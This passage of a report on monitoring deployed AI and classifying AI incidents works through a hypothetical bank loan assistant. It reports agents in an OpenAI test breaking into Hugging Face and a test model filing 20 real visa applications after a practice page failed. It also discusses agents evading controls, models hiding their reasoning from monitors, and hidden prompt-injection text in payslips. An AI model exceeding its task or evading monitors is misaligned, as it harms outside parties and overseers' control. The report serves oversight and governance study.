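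A few useful checks don't require knowing the correct answer. The vendor's software can compare the number of pages an applicant uploaded with the number the model received. It can also count how often the output does not fit the expected form, and what share of applications the assistant recommends refusing. Comparing page counts would have exposed the missing payslips on the same day. Any operations team could run these checks, but each one catches only a fault that somebody anticipated.

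### What Article 72 requires

The AI Act defines a post-market monitoring system as everything a provider does to collect and review experience from the use of its systems (reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*). The purpose is to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, so a provider that collects data but never acts on it does not fulfil that purpose.

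The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, the Commission's online edition of the amended text, requires the provider of a high-risk system to set up and document monitoring in proportion to the technology and its risks. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. Waiting for complaints, or looking into whatever happens to catch its attention, is therefore not enough. The data can come from deployers or other sources, and must let the provider evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy and human oversight.

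Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how its system interacts with other AI systems. Suppose the bank uses a second AI system to detect forged documents, and the assistant receives only applications that pass. If an update makes the forgery detector reject most photographed payslips, the assistant receives fewer applications from people with weekly wages, and its refusal rate falls. A vendor that studied only its own product might mistake this for an improvement. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 155*, from the Act's preamble, extends the analysis to other devices and software. It also specifically mentions systems that keep learning after sale. The loan assistant does not learn from the applications it reads, but each new model version from the supplier also changes it after sale.

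All this must follow a written plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. The original Act required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The Digital Omnibus, published as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), removed the Commission's power to do so. Its stated reasons are that the EU should harmonise such details only where strictly necessary, and that providers need room to fit monitoring to their own organisation. The plan is still compulsory, but the guidance that the Commission must give providers by September 2027 will include only a voluntary template.

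The change spares small vendors some paperwork, but it makes plans harder to compare. Article 72 doesn't specify what to measure, how often to measure it, or what level should trigger an alarm, so two vendors of similar assistants could write very different plans and both claim to comply. A useful plan for the loan assistant would at least cover what the vendor measures, where the data comes from, how large a change triggers an alarm, and who has the authority to act on it.

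The bank, as deployer, has a separate and lighter duty to monitor the assistant on the basis of the vendor's instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the vendor. If the bank has reason to think that using the assistant as instructed endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must also suspend its use. According to the European Commission's page on Article 26, a bank fulfils the monitoring part of this duty by complying with the governance rules in financial services law. In practice, the instructions for use are the vendor's best chance to obtain data. If the vendor does not use them to ask the bank to record overrides and complaints, it will have trouble getting those records later.

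A bank that built its own assistant would also be the provider. Article 72 would then let it add the required monitoring to the arrangements it already has under financial services law, as long as these protect people equally well. The vendor in the example cannot do this because it is not a financial institution.

### Six kinds of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation of what practitioners monitor and what obstacles they face. The team drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, partly by having three language models sort the abstracts. In April and May 2025, it held three online workshops with 33 experts from federal agencies, 26 from outside government and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but the paper gives a total of over 250.)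 The review grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted statements from the papers and workshops into six categories.

| Category | Question | What software teams already do | What the loan assistant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Test whether the program follows its specification | Whether recommendations are right |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Nearly all of it: uptime, latency, errors, capacity | The cost of each call to the model |
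| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | Usage statistics and surveys | Whether employees check recommendations or simply confirm them |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Watch for intruders and known vulnerabilities | Text hidden in a payslip that tells the model to recommend acceptance |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and standards? | Check access rights and data protection | The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems |
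| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Very little | Whether some groups lose access to credit across many banks |

The first two columns follow NIST, and the other two are a judgement about ordinary practice. Software teams cover operations almost completely and have a good start on security and compliance. They cover functionality only where a specification defines the right answer. Rao and colleagues note that the automated testing and monitoring tools of the past two decades provide only a small part of what advanced AI needs.

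Workshop participants and papers discussed operations relatively little, which fits the view that this part is mostly solved. The longest list of problems concerned human factors, such as how people change their behaviour as they get used to a system, and it included the underuse of telemetry. For example, the bank's web log already records that employee 117 spent 28 seconds on a file, but the bank learns something from that only if somebody calculates the typical review time each month and notices that it is falling.

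Across all categories, participants complained that they lacked trusted standards. Many did not know what to measure, what level of performance to compare it with, or what to do when a measurement looked wrong. Some warned against measuring whatever is easy to collect, and noted that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim for it (Goodhart's law). If the vendor promises the bank a low rate of overrides, for instance, the easiest way to keep the promise is to make overriding inconvenient.

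The study surveys opinion and does not test any monitoring method. Its literature review stops in June 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026. The study is strong evidence of what practitioners found difficult at that time, but weaker evidence of which difficulties matter most.

### Drift

One participant asked how to detect that a model has become stale. A model can become stale without changing, because the conditions in which it is used change. Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs or in how those inputs relate to correct outputs.

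In the first case, the bank might start to advertise to freelancers, so that more applicants have irregular income. The assistant may assess each kind of applicant as well as before, but more of them are now the difficult kind. In the second case, a large local employer might replace permanent jobs with short contracts. Its workers' payslips look the same as last year's, but they are weaker evidence of whether the worker can repay a loan over five years. If the supplier updates the model, the system itself has changed, so this is not drift, but the bank may notice it in the same way.

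| What changed | Measurement that shows it | Earliest sign |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Shares of each kind of applicant | Within days |
| How inputs relate to correct outputs | Repayments, or careful review of decisions | Weeks to months |
| The model or its software | The log, and repeated tests on the same old applications | Within a day |

Banks have long measured input drift in credit scoring with the population stability index. It compares each group's share of applicants now, *p*, with its share in a reference period, *q*, and adds up the results over all groups:

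PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

A group that has grown gives a positive difference and a positive logarithm. A group that has shrunk gives two negative numbers, whose product is again positive. Changes in opposite directions therefore cannot cancel out. Suppose the assistant's applicants have changed as follows since its launch:

| Applicants' income | Share at launch (q) | Share now (p) | (p − q) · ln(p / q) |
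|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly salary | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Weekly wages | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Irregular income | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| **Total** | | | **0.063** |

The customary alarm level is 0.1, so an index of about 0.06 does not trigger an alarm, even though the share of applicants with irregular income has grown by half. If the assistant wrongly refuses 6% of them and 1% of everyone else, its overall rate of wrong refusals has risen by a quarter, from 2% to 2.5%. If applicants with irregular income continued to replace salaried ones, the index would reach 0.1 only when about 33% of applicants had irregular income.

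The fixed alarm level also does not adjust for the number of applicants. With 100 applications in each period, chance alone would produce an average index of about 0.04 for three groups. With 10,000 in each, it would produce about 0.0004. A bank with 10,000 applications per period can therefore be sure that an index of 0.06 reflects a real change, but it still has to decide whether the change matters. It should base its alarm level on the cost of errors in each group rather than on custom.

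For an assistant that reads documents, somebody first has to sort free text and photographs into groups that software can count. The vendor might track income type, language, number of pages and image quality, but would miss drift in anything else. The index also cannot detect the effect of the short contracts, because every applicant would still fall into the same group as before. To notice that effect, somebody has to check whether decisions are right.

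### How many decisions to check

Suppose the assistant's rate of wrong refusals rises from 2% to 3% of all decisions. The bank wants to detect this by having experts check a random sample of decisions before and after. The number it needs in each period is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ is 0.02 and p₂ is 0.03. The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%: if nothing has changed, the comparison raises a false alarm one time in twenty. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%: if the rate really has risen to 3%, the comparison detects it four times out of five. The bracket comes to 0.0487 and the squared difference to 0.0001, so the bank needs about 3,800 checked decisions per period.

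At fifteen minutes per file, 3,800 checks take 950 hours, or about six people working full time for a month. Even then, the bank will miss a real rise of this size one time in five. If it repeats the comparison every month, it should also expect a false alarm, showing either a rise or a fall, about once every twenty months. An operations team can measure a server's error rate from all its requests with almost no effort, so on a busy website it can detect a rise from 2% to 3% within minutes.

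The bank can greatly reduce the work by checking only refusals. If the assistant refuses 30% of applicants in both periods, wrong refusals rise from 6.7% to 10% of all refusals, and the same formula gives about 1,100 files per period. However, the bank would need another sample to learn whether the assistant has started to accept people who cannot afford their loans.

Worsening performance is harder to detect in small groups. To detect a rise from 2% to 3% within one group, the bank needs 3,800 checked decisions from that group. If the bank handles 10,000 applications a month and the group makes up 5% of applicants, collecting that many takes nearly eight months. An assistant could treat a small minority worse for most of a year before ordinary statistics showed it. The bank can detect differences larger than one percentage point sooner. It can also detect some differences sooner by running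 the same application with and without details that suggest a person's origin.

### Late and missing answers

The calculation works only if the experts know which refusals were wrong. Statisticians call the correct answers used to check a system ground truth. Rao and colleagues quote research which found that, for systems in use, these answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable", and the loan assistant has all three problems.

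The bank has to wait months to see whether accepted applicants default. If the first repayment is due a month after the loan and the bank counts a borrower as in default once a payment is 90 days overdue, the first defaults appear about four months after the decision. By then the assistant has processed another 40,000 applications. The bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

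Lenders can lend to a few randomly chosen applicants whom they would otherwise refuse, to see whether they repay. This gives unbiased data, but too slowly to warn the bank in time that its system has got worse. If the bank did this for 1% of its 3,000 monthly refusals, it would make 30 such loans a month and need about three years to collect 1,100 results. Some of these borrowers would be unable to repay, which would harm them as well as the bank.

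Expert review is faster. A second employee judges the file without seeing the assistant's recommendation, and the bank compares the two judgments. But reviewers also make mistakes. If 200 of the assistant's 3,000 refusals a month are wrong, and reviewers misjudge 5% of the other 2,800, they report about 140 correct refusals as errors. The bank can still follow the trend as long as the reviewers stay equally strict, but it should not quote the figure as the assistant's true error rate.

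Complaints and overrides are the easiest signals to collect and the easiest to misread. Applicants complain if they know how to and expect it to help. One participant in the NIST workshops expected that users would ignore automated requests for feedback, or that only unhappy users would respond. An employee who confirms recommendations after 28 seconds rarely overrides them, however bad they are.

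The vendor can also keep a few hundred old applications with agreed answers and run them through the assistant every night. Software teams similarly send artificial requests to a website to check that it works. The nightly test quickly catches a bad model update, but it cannot catch drift, since the old applications stay the same while the real ones change.

None of these methods is good enough alone. A sensible combination for the loan assistant would be nightly tests for changes in the model, weekly measurements of the inputs, a monthly sample of refusals for experts to review, and repayment data as a late check on the other three.

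### Who can see what

Article 72 requires the vendor to monitor the system, but the bank has most of the evidence: complaints, overridden recommendations and repayments. The model supplier could notice that a new version reads photographs badly for all its customers, but it does not know what happened to any applicant.

Other industries using AI have the same difficulty. Rao and colleagues cite transparency research which found that developers do not know how customers use their models unless a deployer monitors that use and tells them. They list several obstacles to sharing this information. Activity logs may contain personal data that the deployer cannot legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Companies also have little incentive to disclose facts that make them look bad. When people can download a model and run it on their own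 computers, its developer may not see any of that use and cannot withdraw the model.

The bank can share much of what the vendor needs without sharing files. It could send monthly counts of applications, refusals, overrides, complaints and defaults, split by assistant version and income type. The vendor can see from these counts that version 4.2.1 has more overrides than version 4.2.0, but it needs a small number of complete cases to find out why. The contract should specify how the vendor gets those cases.

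Monitoring for discrimination needs even more sensitive data, such as ethnic origin. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, an article that the Omnibus added to the AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems, and deployers, to process such data exceptionally, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the sensitive data, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the data's retention period ends.

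The rule against passing the data on slows repair when the bank detects a problem that the vendor has to fix. The bank may be able to calculate that the assistant refuses one ethnic group more often, but it is not allowed to give the vendor the applicants' ethnic data to help find the cause. It can presumably share the resulting rates, since a rate for a large group reveals nothing about any one person, but the vendor then has to reproduce the problem with its own test cases. The rule protects applicants by limiting the spread of their most sensitive data.

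### Searching millions of conversations

Model suppliers such as Anthropic and OpenAI instead monitor to find the few people who use their models for crime and the few runs in which an agent does something nobody asked for. Staff could not read all the transcripts, so suppliers use classifiers, programs that label each transcript as harmless or suspicious.

Even a good classifier raises mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose ten in a million transcripts are bad, and a classifier catches 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the good ones. It would flag about nine bad transcripts and 1,000 good ones.

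| | Transcripts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 9 |
| Good | 999,990 | about 1,000 |

Of roughly 1,009 alarms, nine are real, which is less than 1%. Most alarms are false even though the false alarm rate is low, because transcripts without a real problem are a hundred thousand times as common as transcripts with one. Human reviewers who find nothing in a hundred alarms in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

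The usual remedy is a second, more expensive check on the flagged transcripts. If it keeps 90% of the bad ones and 1% of the good ones, about eight real alarms and ten false ones remain, which a person can read in an afternoon. This estimate assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but if the first check wrongly flags a harmless transcript, such as a chapter of a crime novel, the second is likely to flag it too.

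Anthropic now has its model Claude do the first check itself, as *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes. After each of Claude's responses, the software adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude then reports whether the user's request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, and gives its reasons in one sentence. This takes little extra computation, because Claude has already processed the conversation and only has to write a few more words.

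In tests on Claude Fable 5, this self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false alarm rate of 1%. That rate would produce 10,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations, so the urgency score matters a great deal. The percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so misuse that both overlook does not lower them. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June 2026 the method has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, which is more telling than the percentages. They describe the method as an additional layer of defence, not a replacement for the others.

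Self-assessment is better at detecting misuse by customers than misconduct by the model, because a model that has knowingly gone beyond its instructions may also describe the conversation misleadingly. A separate monitor seems safer for detecting misconduct by the model.

Classifiers are built to detect kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. To discover new kinds, suppliers also need an overview of how people use their models, but they don't want employees browsing private conversations. Anthropic's tool Clio, which Rao and colleagues discuss, uses a model to summarise each conversation, leaving out identifying details. It then groups similar summaries and shows analysts only the groups large enough to hide any individual. An analyst might see that many users are asking for help with loan applications, but not who they are.

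Clio's developers acknowledge that such summaries lose detail to protect privacy. The summaries also cannot show what a user intended or what happened after the conversation. They omit a single dangerous conversation by design, because a group of one would identify the person. A classifier can pick out one conversation of a known kind, so it complements a summary, which can reveal an unexpected pattern across thousands of accounts.

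A version of this method could be useful to the bank on a much smaller scale. Software could group the reasons the assistant gives for refusals and show how common each group is. If "income could not be confirmed" doubled in a week, employees would see the increase without having to read any bank statements, and someone would check the document reader.

### Monitoring agents

An agent can do harm within minutes, so its monitor has to work while the agent is running. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. It warns that many monitoring techniques are new, that their limits are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful could become less effective as AI develops.

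One of those techniques is to have a second model read the agent's written reasoning. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI wrote that its current reasoning monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

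That is OpenAI's estimate of its own tool, though the simpler part, that a monitor detects nothing while it is switched off, needs no estimate. Operations teams guard against this by setting an alarm for when monitoring data stops arriving. Article 72 would not have helped, because it covers high-risk products on the market and these agents were running a test inside the company.

Monitoring an agent by reading its reasoning works only as long as the reasoning contains the relevant thoughts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the first concern Lindsey raises in explaining why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what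 happens inside models, has turned towards safety work that can produce benefits within 6 to 18 months.

The alternative is to monitor a model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading its input and producing its output. Tools can translate some of this activity into text, which people or other programs can search for signs of trouble. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be a main safeguard. They add evidence that an agent cannot hide simply by omitting it from its written reasoning, but a supplier still needs classifiers, reasoning monitors and limits on what the agent can do.

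Only someone who runs the model can read its activations. In the example, that is the model supplier, so neither the vendor nor the bank could operate such a monitor. The vendor could ask the supplier to alert it whenever a monitor flags one of the assistant's requests, and should ask in the same contract how often those alerts are wrong.

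## Incidents: what counts as one

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone has to decide what kind of event it has detected. An operations team can usually tell whether the service is down or an intruder has got in. On 14 March 2028, the bank refused a loan to an applicant who qualified, but there was no outage or intrusion. Whether that refusal was an incident depends on the definition, because some definitions require harm and others require only that the system broke a limit someone had set for it.

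### Defects and events

Bugs, vulnerabilities and flaws are defects, which a system can have for years before anything happens. A bug is a mistake in a program's code or settings that makes it behave in a way its engineers didn't intend. The document reader that dropped two payslips without a warning probably has a bug.

A vulnerability is something an attacker can exploit, and it need not involve a bug. If an applicant can hide text in a payslip that makes the assistant recommend acceptance, the assistant has a vulnerability, even if every line of its code does what the engineers intended.

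A flaw is any repeatable defect in an AI system's behaviour, whether or not an attacker could use it. A tendency to undervalue irregular income is a flaw. "Bug" is a poor word for it because no engineer can point to the line of code that causes it. Since a model's output varies, "repeatable" has to refer to how often the defect occurs. An assistant that wrongly refuses the same application in about 2% of runs, week after week, has a flaw, even though most attempts to reproduce the error will fail.

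An incident is an event with a time and a place. Defects cause many incidents, but an incident can also happen without one. For example, an employee who uses a valid password to look up a neighbour's bank statements causes a cybersecurity incident even though the software works correctly.

### The definitions side by side

Most definitions of an AI incident are recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* reports that only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI by July 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, wrote two definitions to help governments compare events, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) reproduces them. The newest definitions are in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency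 (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its terms use "SI" for "super intelligence", the US government's name for advanced AI.

| Term | Elements | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity incident (NIST SP 800-61r3) | An occurrence that, without lawful authority, actually or imminently jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or an information system; or that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, a law, security policy, security procedure or acceptable use policy | No |
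| AI incident (OECD) | An event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI directly or indirectly leads to injury or harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights, or breaches of law protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment | Yes |
| AI hazard (OECD) | An event in which the development or use of AI is potentially harmful | No |
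| Serious incident (AI Act, Article 3(49)) | An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment | Yes |
| Critical safety incident (California SB 53) | Unauthorised access to, changes to or removal of a frontier model's weights, resulting in death or bodily injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised; loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury; or a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Yes, except for deception |
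| SI control incident (NIST, NSA and CISA) | One or more SI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures, which the operator imposed to define the task or ensure human oversight | No |
| SI control near miss (NIST, NSA and CISA) | An occurrence that did not result in a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one | No |

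Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if a frontier model threatens to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

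*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* observes that the Act is built around risk, yet defines a serious incident as a risk that has already materialised. If the assistant recommends hundreds of unlawful refusals and employees overrule all of them, no serious incident has occurred under the Act, although the event is a hazard in OECD terms.

Whether an event is a near miss depends on how an incident is defined. An agent that evades its controls without harming anyone has caused a control incident, but under the AI Act's definition of an incident the same event is at most a near miss, a category the Act itself doesn't include. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the term appears in three measures of the Code of Practice, which developers of general-purpose models can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act.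 One of these measures requires a developer to reassess its whole safety framework if serious incidents or near misses suggest that its risks are no longer acceptable.

### Source and target

According to the three US agencies, NIST's older definition covers cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target, while theirs covers control incidents, in which the AI system is the source. If an agent breaks into another company's server, the event is both, because the agent is the source and the server is the target. An agent can also cause a control incident without compromising any computer, for example by moving a machine, making a payment or writing to outsiders without permission.

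The key word in the definition is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. If an assistant recommends acceptance because an attacker hid that instruction in a payslip, the event is primarily a cybersecurity incident, not a control incident. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, notes that the two kinds of event can produce similar headlines. They need different repairs. After an attack, engineers close the route the attacker used, while after a control incident they have to find out why the agent went beyond its task and why nothing stopped it.

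It can be difficult to tell whether an agent acted without instruction or followed an instruction in something it read. An agent may read hundreds of web pages in one run, and any of them could contain an instruction. Unless the operator kept the full transcript, including what the agent read, nobody can show that the action was uninstructed.

The distinction between source and target is also not always clear. The second half of NIST's cybersecurity definition covers violations of security policy, even if no target is compromised. An agent that switches off its own monitoring breaks such a policy, so a company could treat the event as a cybersecurity incident under its existing procedures. The new term is still useful because a security team trained to look for intruders may not investigate when it finds none.

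"Significant" has no definition. The agencies tell organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses, and leave a common severity scale to future work.

### What the Commission's draft guidance adds

The AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, is meant to fill this gap. The Commission published the draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the guidance among the documents that the Commission would develop during 2026. The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by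 early December 2026, so the vendor has only the draft to work from. The draft does not cover general-purpose models, whose providers report under Article 55.

In the draft, an incident is an unplanned deviation in how a system performs. A malfunction is a failure to perform as intended or to reach the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. The draft does not strictly separate the two, and its examples of incidents or malfunctions include misclassifications, large drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. The refusal of 14 March clearly qualifies, but the Act does not require anyone to report an incident that is not serious, so whether it must be reported depends largely on what it led to.

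Under the draft guidance, an incident causes harm if the harm would not have occurred in the form it did without the incident. Lawyers call this a "but for" test, as DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains. It only has to be probable that the harm would not have occurred otherwise. The cause can also be indirect. In one of the draft's examples, which is very close to the bank's case, a credit scoring system wrongly marks a person as unreliable and a lender refuses the loan because of it. The vendor therefore cannot argue that an incident doesn't count because employee 117 made the final decision.

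However, causation should count only where people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and the draft excludes harm from unexpected errors by users. Confirming a refusal after 28 seconds is careless, but a vendor would struggle to call it unexpected, because it is a very predictable way to use an assistant that is usually right.

The draft's most important step is to narrow which breaches of fundamental rights providers must report. Article 3(49) requires "serious" harm to health, property or the environment, but for rights it requires only a breach of the law. The Commission wants providers to report only breaches that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", arguing that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. The argument is practical, but a court might not read "serious" into a part of the definition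 that omits it. The OECD's separate definition of a serious AI incident does require a serious violation of human rights.

### The definitions applied to five cases

The table applies the definitions to four hard cases and to the hidden text in the payslip.

| Case | Cybersecurity incident | AI incident (OECD) | Serious incident (AI Act) | Critical safety incident (SB 53) | SI control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
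| The assistant refuses one ethnic group more often, with no outage | No | Yes, if the difference is unlawful | Yes, if it is unlawful and, under the draft guidance, on a large scale | No | No |
| A doctor follows wrong advice from an AI system, and a patient suffers serious harm | No | Yes | Yes, if the system's error probably caused the harm | No | No |
| A test model files 20 visa applications on a live government site | Probably not | Hazard only | No | No | Yes, if the actions were "significant" |
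| Agents break into Hugging Face during an internal test | Yes | Probably, as harm to property | Disputed | No, according to California officials | Yes |
| Hidden text in a payslip makes the assistant recommend a loan | Yes | Only if it leads to a loss | No | No | No |

None of the cases meets every definition. The loan and medical cases, in which ordinary people are harmed, meet neither of the two definitions that security teams would use.

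### Discrimination without an outage

Suppose the assistant replies to every applicant on time but wrongly refuses 6% of applicants from one ethnic group and 2% of everyone else. The group makes up 500 of the bank's 10,000 monthly applicants, so the assistant wrongly refuses 30 of them a month instead of the 10 it would refuse at the 2% rate. That makes 20 extra wrongful refusals a month, or 240 a year.

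Under EU law, a practice that seems neutral but puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is discrimination unless it is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim, so a difference in rates is not automatically a breach. Here the extra refusals are errors, which are hard to justify. But the bank cannot know whether it has had a serious incident until somebody makes that legal judgement, and an engineer reading the log cannot make it.

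The bank then has to decide whether 240 people a year is a large scale, because the draft gives no number. One of the draft's examples of a reportable breach is a credit scoring system that excludes people with names from a certain region. This suggests that the Commission has cases like the bank's in mind, although the assistant disadvantages the group rather than excluding it. If the vendor has sold the same assistant to twenty banks of this size, the total is 4,800 people a year, and only the vendor can add them up. Scale matters here because, according to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, AI systems in financial services trigger additional AI Act reports only for incidents that involve fundamental rights.

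**Harm without malfunction.** The assistant in this case may be working as documented. If the vendor promises that it will wrongly refuse no more than 3% of applicants overall, its actual rate of 2.2% is within that limit. If it has treated the group worse since its first day, its performance has not deviated from an earlier level either. Taken literally, the draft's explanations of "incident" and "malfunction" would then exclude the case, although its examples of discrimination plainly imply that such cases count. Those explanations would also let a vendor reduce its number of malfunctions by promising less.

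Other definitions avoid this problem. The OECD's covers harm from the use of an AI system as well as from its malfunction. European law on medical devices, which the draft quotes, covers undesirable side effects, inadequate information from the manufacturer, and errors that a device's design encourages. A final version of the guidance could state that harm from a system working as designed also counts. Until then, the vendor can best protect itself by documenting how accurate the assistant should be for each group of applicants, so that unequal treatment at least counts as a failure to perform as promised.

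Harm can build up slowly through refusals that each look normal, so that nobody can name the day on which the incident happened. The OECD allows for "a series of events", but the AI Act refers to an incident or malfunctioning, in the singular. The Act has a separate category for widespread infringements, which harm people's collective interests across several countries. However, the draft applies that category only to events that are already serious incidents, so small harms that add up must still meet the ordinary test for a serious incident.

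Security teams rarely face this difficulty, because a break-in starts at a definite time, even if they discover it late. The bank can set a starting point by agreeing on a trigger in advance, as software teams do for postmortems. It might open an internal incident whenever expert reviewers find that the assistant wrongly refuses one group at least two percentage points more often than the others. About 370 reviewed decisions from each group would usually be enough to detect a gap this large, by the formula used for the monthly checks. Meeting the trigger gives the case a date and an employee responsible for it, but does not prove a breach of the law.

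### Wrong advice that a doctor follows

An AI system misses a tumour on a scan. The doctor trusts the result and sends the patient home, and the patient's condition becomes life-threatening. The draft guidance uses almost this example to explain indirect causation, and it lists a life-threatening illness among serious harms to health. Nobody attacked the system and it did nothing beyond its task, so neither a security team nor a team watching for control incidents would have a reason to record an incident.

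The doctor might have missed the tumour even without the system. Suppose that doctors miss 20% of such tumours when working alone and 60% after seeing a wrong all-clear. Of 100 patients whose doctors see a wrong all-clear, 60 leave without a diagnosis, and 20 of them would have done so without the system. If a wrong all-clear never helps a doctor find a tumour, the system is responsible for the other 40. The probability that it caused the harm to any one undiagnosed patient is therefore 40 in 60, or about 67%, which meets the draft's test of more probable than not. If doctors working alone missed 40%, the probability would be about 33%, and the case would not meet the test. To apply the test, a provider needs to know how often doctors miss these tumours without its product.

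Whether an event counts as an incident also depends on what the system is for. A doctor who reads scans with a product sold for that purpose is using it as intended. A doctor who pastes a patient's symptoms into a general chatbot may be using it in a way its provider never intended but could easily foresee. The patient may be just as ill in either case, but Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, which a general chatbot normally is not.

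If the doctor notices the error in time, the OECD calls the event a hazard, and the AI Act has no term for it. But the system's output is the same whether or not the doctor notices, and the next doctor may be more tired and miss the error.

### Twenty visa applications

Hoefer describes an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page did not load, so the model searched for the real form, found it on the State Department's public website and submitted it. It sent 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic reported the episode to the government voluntarily.

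The practice page's failure to load was an ordinary software fault. A conventional test script would have stopped with an error message, because its author had given it only one address to visit. The agent had a goal instead, and found another way to reach it. There was no hacking, by the model or against it, and the form accepted what the model sent. The new definition is meant to capture this kind of event.

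Hoefer concludes that the episode looks a lot like a control incident, which seems right. The instruction to use a practice copy limited the task, at least implicitly, and nobody told the model to go to the live site. It is less clear whether the actions were "significant". A single incomplete form that nobody processes is trivial, but twenty in another organisation's official records over several months are harder to dismiss, especially since the same behaviour with a payment form could have cost somebody money.

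Nobody was injured and no infrastructure failed in the episode, so it is neither a serious incident nor a critical safety incident. It could count as a cybersecurity incident only if the submissions violated a law or the website's terms of use, and classifying it that way would stretch a definition that security teams use for attacks.

### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

In July 2026, AI agents that were supposed to stay inside an OpenAI test environment broke into Hugging Face. The breach was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI, which had asked its agents to attack test targets, not another company. Whether the breach had to be reported to an AI regulator depended on California and EU law, not on either label.

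California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from GovAI, an AI governance research institute. The text of SB 53 supports them. The agents arguably escaped their developer's control, but the law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The best counterargument relies on the law's deception provision, which requires no injury, because the agents did get past internal controls. But a model can get past a control without deceiving anyone, and the provision also requires the behaviour to show materially increased catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, find that no escape so far has clearly met this standard. They add that New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, both effective from 2027, use essentially the same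 definition and so will have the same gap.

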